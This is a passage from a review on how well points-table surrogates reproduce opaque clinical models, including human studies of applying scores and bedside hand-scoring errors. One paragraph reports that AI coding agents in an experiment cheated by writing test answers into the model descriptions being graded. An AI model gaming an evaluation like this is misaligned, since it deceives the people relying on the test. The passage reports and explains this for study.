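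Later studies also found gaps, but they tested explanations of single predictions rather than global surrogates. In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) simulated 20,000 people to see what causes the gaps. When the link between a predictor and the outcome differed strongly between two groups, the fidelity of explanations for a neural network differed by up to 27.6 percentage points between the groups. A shortage of training data from part of one group's range produced gaps of up to 4.5 points, and having fewer people overall from one group produced gaps of up to 1.6 points.

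Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) extended the question to text in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, testing six explanation methods on five language models. Many of their test sentences came in pairs that differed only in words such as "he" and "she". Every method could produce explanations of significantly different quality for the two sexes, even when the model had been trained on balanced data. None of this is direct evidence about clinical points tables, and hardly anyone has published the fidelity of those tables separately for each group.

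Someone can also deliberately build a surrogate that misrepresents its model. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) discusses the literature on "fairwashing", in which a surrogate can look fairer than its model while agreeing with it closely.

### What a test can establish

Suppose an overseer runs 299 randomly chosen patients through the score and the model and finds no disagreement. If the true fidelity were 99% or lower, the chance of such a clean result would be at most

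$$0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495$$

If the score and the model agree on all 299 patients in a random sample, the overseer can claim with 95% confidence that the score's fidelity, the share of all patients on whom the two agree, is at least 99%. At the same confidence level, the overseer would need 59 patients to claim a fidelity of at least 95% and 2,995 to claim at least 99.9%. If one disagreement is allowed, the sample needed for 99% rises from 299 to 473.

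A score with a true fidelity of 99.9% would fail this test about a quarter of the time, and the points tables described so far have much lower fidelity. For most of them, the overseer can only estimate the rate of disagreement. If the score and the model agree on 900 of 1,000 patients, the 95% confidence interval for fidelity runs from about 88% to 92%.

A sample with no disagreements also tells an overseer less about the patients who matter most, those the model flags. If the model flags 5% of patients, a random sample of 299 will include about 15 flagged patients, and 15 matches in a row support a fidelity of only about 82% among them. An overseer should therefore sample flagged patients separately, and do the same for small patient groups. Finding 299 members of a group that makes up 5% of patients takes about 6,000 patients if they are sampled at random, but only 299 if they are drawn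 directly from the group.

The calculation assumes that the test patients are a random sample of the population and that the builder didn't use them to make the score. Near-duplicates can break the second assumption unnoticed. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026) describes a surrogate for a computer simulation of the human body. The simulation runs came in 20 chains, and within a chain each run differed from the one before in only one of seven inputs. A standard check on held-out runs gave $R^2$ values from 0.949 to 0.9998, but almost every held-out run had a near-duplicate among the runs used for fitting. A fair test had to hold out whole chains. In hospital data, the equivalent is to keep all of a patient's records on the same side of the split.

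The result applies only to the hospital and model version that the overseer tested, but the overseer can resubmit the same 299 patients after an update to check for changes. If the new version changes 1% of all answers, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 299 patients' answers will be different.

Only a proof, not a test on a sample, can establish that a surrogate matches its model on every possible input, and proofs are hard to get even for fairly simple models. Vidal and Ferry note that deciding whether a single decision tree always agrees with a given collection of trees is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. They suggest requiring an exact match only on plausible inputs, such as those that resemble real patients. For approximate surrogates, *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends marking the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable. A points table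 could do this with a printed line telling users not to rely on the total for patients who have a particular pair of conditions.

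## Experiments on people reproducing a model's output

In nearly all the comparisons so far, software computed the score, which ruled out the mistakes an overseer will make when applying it by hand. Computer scientists have studied such mistakes in online experiments where people read a model, or a simple stand-in for one, and try to work out its output. Participants often do badly, even with models that researchers call interpretable.

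### Worksheets for small models

Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online, all with at least a high-school education, and analysed the answers of the 930 who got a simple addition question right and said at the end that they had really tried. Each person worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. The models classified made-up data with two to five inputs, which were labelled only with letters so that subject knowledge couldn't help.

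The worksheet for the logistic regression had one line per input. Participants multiplied each input, a number such as −218, by a weight such as 0.2, wrote down the products, and added them and a constant to get a total. They then computed $1/(1+2.7^{-\text{total}})$ and answered "yes" if the result was at least 0.5. They could have skipped this formula and checked whether the total was at least 0, which is equivalent. For the neural network, they filled in a similar worksheet for each unit, with one page per layer.

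Participants then saw the same case with one input slightly changed. They could look at their earlier working but had no new worksheet. The correct answer was "yes" in half of the cases on each question, and the change altered the output in half of the cases. Someone guessing would therefore get each question right 50% of the time and both right 25% of the time.

| Model | Right on the original case | Right on the altered case | Right on both |
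| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

These percentages flatter the participants, since someone with no idea still gets half of the answers right. Suppose that a share $k$ of people work out the answer and the rest guess. Then accuracy is $k + (1-k)/2$, so

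$$k = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$$

On the original cases, $k$ is 54% for the decision tree, 27% for the logistic regression and 20% for the neural network. On the altered cases, $k$ for the neural network falls to 7%, which Slack and colleagues could not distinguish from guessing.

The 27% for logistic regression is the most relevant result for a points table, because both are weighted sums. With five inputs, the worksheet takes about 15 steps: five multiplications, five additions, four operations in the final formula and a comparison. If slips alone explained the result, people would have to get at least one step in twelve wrong, and probably more, since many small slips leave the answer unchanged. That error rate seems high for people who could use a calculator. Slack and colleagues suspect that some participants tried but didn't understand the task.

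People were much quicker on the altered cases, so they were probably adjusting their earlier answer instead of starting again. This works for a weighted sum because changing one input by 4 changes the total by 4 times its weight, but it also carries over any earlier mistake. That may be why 46% of people got both regression questions right, rather than the 40% expected if their two answers were independent.

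### Which kinds of complexity matter

Slack and colleagues also counted the operations each model needs, hoping to predict how hard it would be to follow. In a decision tree, each branch takes three operations and the end of the path takes two more, so a path with five branches takes 17 and one with ten takes 32. People took longer as the count rose, and some spent more than half an hour on a neural network. Accuracy clearly fell with the count for decision trees but not for logistic regressions or neural networks, perhaps because the counts for those two varied less. People consistently failed on the largest networks, which needed more than 100 operations, but no tree or regression in the study needed that many, so the number of operations may not be why they failed.

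A count of operations also gives easy and hard steps equal weight. By the rough count above, CHA2DS2-VASc takes about 16 steps (eight yes-or-no checks, seven additions and a comparison), one more than the five-input regression, but adding 1 to 3 is far easier than multiplying −218 by 0.2.

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), by Isaac Lage and colleagues, compares three kinds of complexity in decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules. The researchers gave people sets with longer rules, variables repeated across rules, or newly defined concepts. New concepts affected performance more than repeated variables did. Slack and colleagues, summarising this work, report that across six studies with 900 people, more complicated rules took longer to use, but complexity had no significant link with accuracy.

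The evidence on accuracy isn't entirely consistent. An earlier version, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), recruited 100 people for each of six experiments and found that accuracy fell slightly as explanations got longer, but not as they introduced more concepts. It excluded people who did poorly on the practice questions, up to 27 of the 100 in an experiment, which probably raised overall accuracy and may have hidden some of the effect of complexity.

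In a points table, a row such as "vascular disease" is a defined concept, because the user has to know which diagnoses count. If Lage and colleagues' result carries over, that row may take more effort than a row for an everyday fact such as age. An auditor probably has the extra time, but a doctor in a busy clinic may not.

### Visible weights and missed mistakes

Seeing how a model works can also distract people from the case they are judging. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people used a linear model to estimate the prices of apartments in New York. The first experiment divided 1,250 people into five groups. Four groups saw a model with two or eight features and with its weights visible or hidden, while the fifth had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each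 apartment, and the rounded predictions were identical for all four model groups, so those four groups differed only in how the model was presented.

In an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants practised on ten apartments, then estimated what price a model would predict for each of 12 more before seeing its prediction. People who could see the weights of the two-feature model predicted its output best, which supports keeping score tables short. People who could see all eight weights of a larger model did worse than those who saw none, but this comparison wasn't planned in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main results.

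The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who could see the model's weights were less likely to correct these mistakes than people who could not. A short, visible model also did not make people follow the predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, although the model was more accurate than they were. A second experiment used lower prices, typical of the United States as a whole, and the results were much the same.

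The explanation seems to be that people busy with the weights were overloaded with information and didn't notice the odd combination of rooms. In the third experiment, participants estimated the price before they saw the model, and those who could see the weights then corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and for them the difference between visible and hidden weights almost disappeared.

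An overseer could copy the first remedy by forming an opinion of the patient before adding up the points. The second is much like printing a warning on the table about particular pairs of conditions. However, the apartment task tested whether people noticed a model's errors about the world, not a surrogate's errors about a model.

### Predicting a neural network from its surrogate

The people in these experiments read the model itself, whereas someone with a surrogate has to predict a model they can't see. In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal compared several kinds of explanation for this purpose. LIME, which fits a weighted sum around a single case, helped people predict a classifier's outputs for tabular data, but a method that shows similar past cases worked better when the inputs changed. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties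 in Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that another study found LIME best for changed inputs. The ranking of methods may therefore differ between experiments.

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) came closest to testing the kind of surrogate an overseer would use. They trained small neural networks to judge the quality of wine and to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, using six attributes for each task. The wine network was right on 85.0% of test cases and the mushroom network on 78.2%. For each network, they fitted two global surrogates: a decision tree and a logistic regression shown to participants as a list of weights. They renamed the classes "Type 1" and "Type 2" to keep participants from relying on what they knew about wine or mushrooms.

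In the main study, 340 people saw the tree, the weights, or a random mixture of the two. Each person predicted the network's class for 40 cases and saw the right answer after each one. The surrogate was on the screen for some cases, and for others people had to remember it. They then worked on another 40 cases, in which they had to change one attribute so that the network would switch to the other class. The researchers chose cases for which each surrogate agreed with the network 90% of the time and the network gave each answer equally often. (They report 27,600 trials in all, although 340 people with 80 trials each would make 27,200.)

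Another 300 people failed a short test on how to read the screen and took no further part. The results therefore describe only about half of the people who tried, and presumably the more capable half. This is how often they matched the network:

| Surrogate | Data | Surrogate on screen | Surrogate hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | Mushrooms | 78.7% | 63.9% |
| Decision tree | Wine | 74.8% | 63.9% |
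| Weights | Mushrooms | 65.6% | No significant difference |
| Weights | Wine | No significant difference | 72.3% |

Guessing would match the network 50% of the time, and applying the surrogate perfectly would match it 90% of the time. With the surrogate on screen, people using the mushroom tree fell 11 percentage points short of that 90%, and people using the mushroom weights fell 24 points short. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that the tree did better on the mushroom task because the relationships there were less linear and the tree was slightly smaller.

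Showing the weights on the screen made no detectable difference, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that people can easily memorise them. But perhaps people made little use of the exact numbers even when they could see them. In preliminary interviews with 24 students, some multiplied roughly and ignored small terms. Others noted only whether each weight was positive or negative and looked at bars showing how high each attribute was. One student said that "the exact math involved is too complicated for me". The tutorial for the main study even suggested concentrating on the attributes that usually contribute most. Showing six weights instead of three also made no significant difference, as one would expect if people relied on only a few of them.

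The 65.6% measures how well people predict a network from a rough impression of its surrogate, not how well they would do if they had to write down every product and add them up, as Slack and colleagues' participants did, or if they only had to add whole-number points.

### Agreement with the surrogate

Bin Rawshan and colleagues report how often people matched the network but not how often they matched the surrogate. They call the second figure redundant because they had fixed the surrogate's fidelity at 90%, but fixing fidelity only limits that figure to a range. People who matched the network on 78.7% of cases could have matched the surrogate on anything from 68.7% to 88.7%, depending on how many of their mistakes fell on cases the surrogate also got wrong.

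If the two kinds of error are independent, the two-gap formula from the first section gives an estimate:

| Surrogate on screen | Matched the network | Estimated match with the surrogate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree, mushrooms | 78.7% | 86% |
| Decision tree, wine | 74.8% | 81% |
| Weights, mushrooms | 65.6% | 70% |

By these estimates, people disagreed with the mushroom weights in 30% of cases, three times as often as the weights disagreed with the network. Even a perfectly faithful surrogate would have helped them only a little, because they would still have matched the network only 70% of the time. The estimates assume that the two kinds of disagreement are independent, which is doubtful because participants saw the network's answer after each case and may have learned where the surrogate went wrong.

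### Finding a change that alters the output

People did much worse when they had to change the network's answer. For wine, they succeeded in 43.6% of trials with the weights and 26.8% with the tree. For mushrooms, success rates didn't differ significantly between the surrogates. Guessing has no fixed success rate in this task, because participants choose which attribute to change and by how much.

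Slack and colleagues' participants did about as well on altered cases as on original ones, at least for trees and regressions. But they were given the changed input and only had to work out the new output. Finding a suitable change means reasoning backwards from the output. Some of the students interviewed did this properly, by working out how far the total had to move and dividing by a weight. Others repeated a change they had made earlier, even though it might not suit the new case.

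Even when a surrogate has high fidelity on real patients, someone who reasons perfectly from it can fail to find the smallest change that would alter the model's decision, which is often what a patient wants to know. Suppose a network flags everyone with a blood pressure of 140 or more, and a surrogate flags everyone with 137 or more. If 3% of patients have readings from 137 to 139, the surrogate's fidelity is 97%. But for a patient at 130, the smallest increase that would change the decision is to 137 according to the surrogate, and the network doesn't flag patients at 137. The same error occurs for every patient below 137.

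Bin Rawshan and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how many of their participants' failures had this cause. However, they also built a computer model of a participant, with imperfect memory and random errors, and fitted it to each person's answers. For these simulated participants, they report agreement with the surrogate separately. On the mushroom data, when the simulated participants calculated the change from the weights on screen, 69.5% of their changes altered the surrogate's answer but 48.9% altered the network's. On the wine data, when the simulated participants moved an attribute across a threshold in the tree on screen, the figures were 61.3% and 33.2%.

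If real people behave like the simulated participants, a large share of their failures happened because the surrogate's boundary was in the wrong place. The simulated participants also did better when they moved further past that boundary, which fits this explanation. But the simulation reproduced people's accuracy less well on this task (a correlation of 0.72) than on prediction (0.91), so its figures can't replace a direct measurement.

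Nofshin and colleagues also combined simulated and real users. They found that people predicting an output need a faithful explanation, while people considering a changed input need a robust one, meaning one that stays much the same for similar cases. Their explanations were weights calculated separately for each case, which can change when the inputs change. A points table has fixed weights, so it is perfectly robust, but it misses interactions between inputs.

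### Correct explanations don't guarantee correct predictions

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied how accurate an explanation was. They showed 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree jagged lines and asked how a simulated AI would classify each one. The class depended on whether one stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley, among random ups and downs of similar size. The explanation was shading that marked where to look, but not whether the stretch contained a peak or a valley. The shading overlapped the right stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on which of four groups a participant was in. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then classified 20 more without it.

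| Overlap with the right stretch | Average accuracy (guessing gives 50%) |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% overlap than at 100%, and dropping to 55% made little further difference. The study was too small to determine whether accuracy is lower at 85% than at 100%, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7.

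Even with perfect shading, only 23 of 51 people got at least 80% of the answers right, and many of the others did no better than guessing. Few people therefore scored near the average of 69%. Of the 23 who predicted well, 12 described the rule correctly, nine described a wrong rule and two described no rule.

People were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the group with 55% overlap, whose accuracy was close to guessing, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with perfect shading. An overseer should therefore test reviewers on cases with known answers, not just ask them whether they can apply a table.

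Baer and colleagues measured correctness by whether the shading was in the right place, which is different from the fidelity of a points table. Participants still had to discover the rule for themselves. A points table states its rule, so people should find it easier to use. The experiment doesn't estimate how often people would apply a points table correctly, but it shows that many people can still fail to predict the output when given an accurate explanation.

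### Language models as readers

Some researchers now use language models in place of human participants, because they are cheaper and faster. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, wrote 200 questions about statistical models fitted to synthetic data. The language model GPT-4o saw only a printed description, such as

$$y = 2.98x_0 + 1.97x_1 + 0.03x_2 + 0.01$$

and had to answer questions about the model's behaviour. Here are some of its results, averaged over hundreds of models:

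| Question | Answers correct |
| --- | --- |
| Predict the output for one input | 90% |
| Predict the output for a different input | 89% |
| Say whether the output rises or falls, and by how much, when one input changes by one unit | 88% |
| Say how much the output changes when two inputs change together | 27% |
| Find the input that produces a given output | 25% |

As in the human results, finding an input was much harder than predicting an output. For the equation above, with the other inputs at zero, the input that gives an output of 6 is $(6-0.01)/2.98$, or about 2.01. Finding it takes one subtraction and one division, so the low success rate is surprising at first.

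It is weak evidence about reading ability, though, because the averages include models whose descriptions don't contain enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o guessed on such questions and was sometimes right. When Singh and colleagues used the newer GPT-5.4, it declined to answer them more often. Results also depended heavily on the question. GPT-4o got 24% on a question with 12 active inputs but 90% on a group of questions with seven to nine.

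GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far weaker than GPT-6 Astra, which Liu and Yang used to imitate clinical models. An overseer who only needs the sum can get it from a current language model or a spreadsheet. It is still unclear whether the tables that are hard for people are also hard for a language model, and Singh and colleagues say they don't know how well their scores reflect what humans can understand.

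Their experiment also shows that such a test can be gamed. Singh and colleagues used the test to guide AI coding agents, which repeatedly redesigned statistical models to make them more accurate and easier for GPT-4o to read. Some agents cheated by writing answers to the test questions into the models' printed descriptions. The researchers discovered this because those models did much worse on questions the agents hadn't seen. A hospital that used a language model to assess a supplier's points table would need to keep its test questions secret to prevent the same kind of cheating.

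### Whole-number points and trained users

None of these experiments tested trained users on applying a table of small whole-number points. Slack and colleagues used decimal weights, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used prices in dollars, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues used weights that reached the hundreds. Most participants were members of the public recruited online, who had less than an hour to learn an unfamiliar task. The 18 clinicians who compared AgentScore's checklists with FasterRisk's tables knew the subject, but they only judged which was easier to apply.

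A nurse who uses the same eight rows every week would probably do better than an online participant multiplying −218 by 0.2. But online participants are given their inputs, while a nurse has to find them in a patient's record and can make mistakes there too.

Rounding a surrogate's weights to whole numbers makes it easier to apply correctly but less faithful to the model, so it matters how much easier it becomes. If a surrogate with decimal weights matched its model for 95% of patients, and people applied it correctly 64% of the time, as they did with Slack and colleagues' regression, they would reproduce the model's answer for about 63% of patients. If rounding lowered fidelity to 85% but raised execution accuracy to 95%, they would reproduce it for about 82%, and the rounded table would be much better for checking by hand. The fidelity figures and the 95% execution accuracy are assumptions,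 but an experiment could measure them.

Such an experiment would randomly assign trained reviewers to use either decimal weights or whole-number points derived from the same model. It would record the total and class each reviewer reached, and compare that class with the surrogate's and the model's. It should include many patients near the threshold, where small errors are most likely to change the class. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 95% accuracy, it would need about 430 independent answers in each group. With one answer per person, that is fewer people than Slack and colleagues recruited.

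## Errors in hand calculation at the bedside

Doctors and nurses have applied point scores to real patients for decades, and researchers have often gone back to check the results.

Scoring a patient takes five steps. For the high blood pressure row of CHA2DS2-VASc, a doctor has to find the readings in the patient's record, judge whether they meet the definition, assign the point, add it to the others and act on the total. An overseer who only wants to reproduce a score can ignore the last step but depends on the other four.

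### Three physicians and a program

van Giersbergen, Korsten and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Improvement in the Preoperative Evaluation*, compared hand scoring with software at a hospital in Eindhoven. The patients were 224 people with atrial rhythm disturbances who attended a clinic before surgery. Three physicians divided the patients among themselves and worked out each CHA2DS2-VASc score from the electronic record. A program then searched the same record, including the free-text notes, using rules that people had written. Where the two results differed, the researchers reread the record and agreed on a true score.

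The physicians and the program agreed completely for only 28% of the patients. The researchers found 224 errors in all (by coincidence, the same as the number of patients) and attributed 197 of them to the physicians:

| Item | Missed by physicians | Missed by program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | 80 | 1 |
| Heart failure | 42 | 12 |
| High blood pressure | 34 | 1 |
| Vascular disease | 20 | 13 |
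| Earlier stroke or other clot | 17 | 0 |
| Age 65 to 74 | 3 | 0 |
| Sex | 1 | 0 |

Missed items explain nearly the whole gap between the physicians' totals and the program's. An earlier stroke or clot earns two points, so the items the physicians missed were worth 214 points and those the program missed were worth 27, a difference of 0.83 points per patient. The physicians' totals were 0.79 points lower on average, so any mistakes in adding must have been rare or have cancelled out.

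It is harder to tell whether the physicians overlooked facts or judged them differently. If they missed diabetes in 80 patients, at least 36% of the group had it. *The effects of misclassification in routine healthcare databases* (van Doorn, Brakenhoff and colleagues, 2017) reported a figure of 22.5% among 2,363 Dutch general-practice patients with atrial fibrillation. The program's rules may explain part of the difference, because they counted a fasting blood glucose above 6 mmol/L, or a non-fasting one above 8, as a sign of diabetes. Van Doorn and colleagues required repeated readings of at least 7.0, or one of at least 11.1. A physician who saw a single reading of 8.5 could reasonably have decided that the patient wasn't diabetic. The researchers who settled the true score also knew the program's answer, which may have biased them towards it. Even excluding the diabetes errors, the physicians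 made 117 of the remaining 143.

van Giersbergen and colleagues report a kappa of 0.42 for the total score, but they calculated it for three very broad bands: 0, 1 to 7, and above 7. The physicians and the program put 92.4% of the patients in the same band. Kappa is low because the program put 206 of the 224 in the middle band, which makes chance agreement high. In all 17 disagreements the physicians chose the lower band, and for six of those patients their total of 0 meant no anticoagulants while the program's total meant treatment. For the totals themselves, the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.859. That figure describes the average of two measurements. For a single measurement, which is what a patient's chart normally contains, it was 0.754.

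### When someone supplies the facts

In *Clinician time used for decision making*, North, Fox and Chaudhry (2016) gave 30 clinicians at the Mayo Clinic a sheet of paper describing one patient, so they didn't have to search for the information. The clinicians also had an online guide with calculators, so they didn't need to add the points themselves. The correct CHA2DS2-VASc total was 4, but four of the 30 got 3, presumably because they overlooked or misread something on the sheet. All four still made the right decision, because the threshold for anticoagulants was 2.

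Most other evidence concerns early warning scores, such as NEWS, which assign points to vital signs. Ward staff may score the same patient several times a day, so researchers have many hand calculations to check.

Two classroom studies gave participants the vital signs and compared scoring on a paper chart with scoring on a handheld device that assigns and adds the points. In *Calculating early warning scores*, Prytherch, Smith and colleagues (2006) collected 84 scores by each method. In *Accuracy and Efficiency of Recording Pediatric Early Warning Scores*, Sefton, Lane and colleagues (2016) asked 23 nurses, medical students and other staff at a children's hospital to score five invented patients on nine components.

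| Result | Paper | Device |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prytherch and colleagues: score wrong or incomplete | 29% | 10% |
| Prytherch and colleagues: score pointed to the wrong action | 14% | 5% |
| Prytherch and colleagues: average time | 68 seconds | 43 seconds |
| Sefton and colleagues: score wrong or missing | 44.3% | 5.4% |
| Sefton and colleagues: average time | 98 seconds | 68 seconds |

In the children's study, 25.2% of the paper scores were too low and 7.8% were too high. In another 7% of cases, the participant picked the chart for the wrong age group. The hospital has five charts because normal pulse and breathing rates change as children grow. Choosing the wrong chart makes even careful scoring unreliable, as does choosing the wrong age column in the 2001 cholesterol guidelines.

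All six errors on the device came from participants entering wrong information, such as how hard the child was working to breathe or whether the nurse was worried. The device did the arithmetic, but participants still had to make those judgements.

### Early warning scores on real wards

Classroom tests may underestimate errors at the bedside. *‘Errors’ and omissions in paper-based early warning scores* (Clifton, Clifton and colleagues, 2015) reports that *Improving accuracy and efficiency of early warning scores in acute care* (2009) tested 26 nurses, who made more errors on the ward than in the classroom even with a handheld computer.

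Clifton and colleagues analysed 16,795 sets of observations that staff on one Oxford ward had recorded on paper for 200 surgical patients. The chart gives points for five vital signs, and a total of 4 or more, or 3 points for any single sign, should trigger an alert. Staff had filled in all five signs and their points in 13,079 sets, and 16.9% of those contained at least one mistake.

They conclude that mistakes in assigning points and mistakes in adding them were about equally common. But they count a total as wrong whenever it differs from the fully correct one, even if the wrong points were added correctly. Their counts suggest that mistakes in assigning points were more common. At least one sign had the wrong points in 2,114 sets, while only 98 of the 10,965 sets with all the right points (less than 1%) had a wrong total. Many of those 10,965 sums were nothing but zeros, so the error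 rate for harder sums was probably higher. In *Less is more*, Christofidis, Hill and colleagues (2015) had 47 novices read realistic charts. They also found more mistakes in assigning points than in adding them on the two chart designs, out of three, that had rows for recording each sign's points.

On the Oxford ward, mistakes were most common when a patient's condition changed. Only 3.0% of observation sets within a run of zero scores contained a mistake, compared with 55.3% of the first sets after such a run. The most likely explanation is that staff expected another zero and wrote one. For patients with a stable total above 0, the error rate was about 28%, both during the stable run and just after it. Errors were no more common at night, although there were fewer staff.

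The mistakes mostly made patients look healthier than they were. Of the 1,554 sets of vital signs that should have led to an alert, 515 (33.1%) didn't have an alerting score. Of the 15,241 that shouldn't have, only 234 (1.5%) did. Staff recorded the right alert status for 95.5% of sets, with a kappa of about 0.71, even though they missed a third of the alerts. They missed 38.8% of alerts when a vital sign was left out, compared with 30.0% in complete sets.

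Other studies found similar or higher error rates. Clifton and colleagues cite Smith and Oakey, who found mistakes in more than 20% of totals during an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease, and Edwards and colleagues, who found an overall error rate of 36%, mostly from assigning the wrong points. *Factors affecting response to National Early Warning Score (NEWS)* (Kolic, Crane and colleagues, 2015) reports that staff on an acute ward in London miscalculated the score for 70 of 370 patients (18.9%). *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* (Difonzo, 2019), a systematic review, reports that these errors were more frequent at higher scores. The novices tested by Christofidis and colleagues also made more errors on sicker patients. Sicker patients are harder to score because their points must be looked up and added, instead of being zero on every row. The average error rate over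 all patients therefore understates the rate for those a model is most likely to flag.

Some published figures are far worse. Difonzo describes a simulation in which only 11% of trained nurses calculated an early warning score correctly. Only 53% of them measured the patient's breathing rate, which the score needs, so most of the failures can't have been arithmetic errors. In another study in the same review, only 1% of measurements taken in the 48 hours before patients went to intensive care had a correct score. In a third, nurses did much better on wards that required observations three times a day than on wards that didn't (70% compared with 2%). The 1% and 2% figures probably mean that staff often hadn't calculated a score at all.

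The largest study in children, *AutoPEWS* (Lockwood, Thomas and colleagues, 2020), also found errors in hand scoring. It examined 23,514 scores at a Colorado children's hospital where nurses scored by hand from a printed card. The points for breathing were at least as high as the recorded breathing rate required in 86% of scores calculated by hand and 99.97% of those calculated by software. The seven apparent software errors were the researchers' own, because they had calculated ages in months while the software used days. The check covered only one part of the score and only errors that made it too low, so the true error rate for hand scoring was probably well above 14%.

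The nurses' totals averaged 0.34, compared with 0.65 for the software. Lockwood and colleagues suspect that nurses who weren't worried about a child sometimes entered a 0 or 1 without going through the card. The Oxford ward's run of zeros fits that explanation.

### Items that need judgement

Agreement between the nurses and the software varied widely across the parts of the children's score. Kappa was 0.59 for breathing, 0.23 for behaviour and 0.20 for circulation. The disagreement could reflect judgement, but the software also used slightly different normal ranges, and the nurses may have skipped some items.

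The Dutch general practice study gives a clearer comparison. Family doctors had entered diagnosis codes during ordinary care, and van Doorn and colleagues later checked them against each patient's complete file, including test results and specialists' letters. In effect, two raters answered the same yes-or-no questions about the same patients, although the second had more information. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.90 for diabetes, 0.76 for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke, 0.71 for high blood pressure, 0.60 for vascular disease and 0.56 for heart failure. Diabetes is defined by blood tests, whereas heart failure is difficult to diagnose without an ultrasound scan of the heart, which family doctors often don't have.

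Each condition is a single row worth one point, so the two look equally simple on the printed table. The Eindhoven study can't show how much two physicians would disagree about them, because only one physician scored each patient.

### Automation moves errors into the data

Software that adds the points correctly can still produce a wrong score if its input data are wrong. When van Doorn and colleagues calculated CHA2DS2-VASc automatically from diagnosis codes, with age and sex from municipal records, the total was correct for 85.0% of patients at a score of 0 but only 40.7% at a score of 7.

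The codes tended to make the totals too high, whereas the physicians in Eindhoven made them too low. The median was 4 from the codes and 3 from the full files. According to the codes, 28.1% of the patients had heart failure, but the files confirmed it in only 18.3%. About 45% of the patients with a heart failure code didn't have the condition. (The paper prints the matching figure, 54.5%, as the code's sensitivity, but this doesn't fit the other numbers. It appears to have swapped sensitivity with the share of coded patients who really had the disease.)

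Diagnosis codes in a patient's record can be wrong. A doctor who suspects heart failure may enter the code, and it stays there if nobody remembers to delete it after tests rule the disease out. Codes can also be missing, for example when a doctor records high blood pressure and coronary disease together as "cardiovascular disease".

The wrong totals hardly affected prediction. The c-statistic for death was 0.685 with the codes and 0.682 with the verified facts, and calibration was similar, so a researcher could use the codes to validate the score with little harm. The errors matter more to an overseer who wants to reproduce one patient's total, because the opaque model may use the codes while the overseer uses the full file, and their totals may then differ.

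The program in Eindhoven also read laboratory results and notes, which probably helped, but it still missed heart failure in 12 patients and vascular disease in 13.

### Acting on the total

A correct total doesn't guarantee the prescribed response. In the London study of 370 patients, 74.1% received an appropriate response. Responses were worse at weekends and at higher scores. *Factors affecting the clinical response to National Early Warning score triggers* (Kolic, McCartney and colleagues, 2014), an abstract on 200 patients, reports an inadequate response for every patient with a NEWS of 5 or more. But only 7% of the patients scored that high, and some of the abstract's percentages are inconsistent with each other, so the larger study is the better guide.

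Some departures from the scoring table are deliberate. *How nurses use National Early Warning Score and Individual Early Warning Score*, based on 180 hours of observation in Danish hospitals, found that nurses adapted the scores to their specialty and experience, although they sometimes left the scoring to students and healthcare assistants.

Clifton and colleagues argue that some of the "errors" on the Oxford charts reflected clinical insight. When staff wrongly failed to record an alert, the patient's next observations were normal enough not to need one 73.2% of the time, compared with 45.8% after a correctly recorded alert. Staff may have seen that the patient was recovering. But the difference could also arise without any insight, because a small slip is most likely to remove an alert when the true total is only just high enough, and these patients are also the most likely to drop below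 the threshold by the next reading. Separating the two explanations would require comparing patients with the same true total.

The distinction matters less to an overseer. A nurse who lowers a score because the patient looks well may be right about the patient, but the score no longer matches the table.

### How long scoring takes

The Mayo clinicians took an average of 36 seconds to calculate CHA2DS2-VASc when given all the facts. The physicians in Eindhoven, who had to search the record, took 48 seconds, and the program took 11. At 48 seconds per patient, one person would need about four hours to score the 299 patients required to test for 99% fidelity, assuming no mismatches are found, which is practical for an occasional audit.

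North and colleagues estimate that a doctor with 1,000 patients would spend 45 minutes calculating CHA2DS2-VASc for those with atrial fibrillation, and about seven hours using a cardiovascular risk calculator for those who might need cholesterol treatment. The Seattle Heart Failure Model, which needs many more inputs, took 171 seconds per patient. North and colleagues suggest that time pressure may be a major reason fewer than 20% of primary care clinicians in an earlier study routinely calculated cardiovascular risk.

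Hospitals have responded by automating the calculation. *The Impact of an Electronic Patient Bedside Observation and Handover System* (Lang, Simmonds and colleagues, 2019) describes how a Nottingham hospital trust replaced a paper procedure, which had at least eight decision points, with software that calculates the early warning score and alerts senior staff. *Strengths and limitations of Early Warning Scores* (Downey, Tahir and colleagues, 2017), a review of 232 studies, concludes that automation can partly overcome inaccurate recording and user error.

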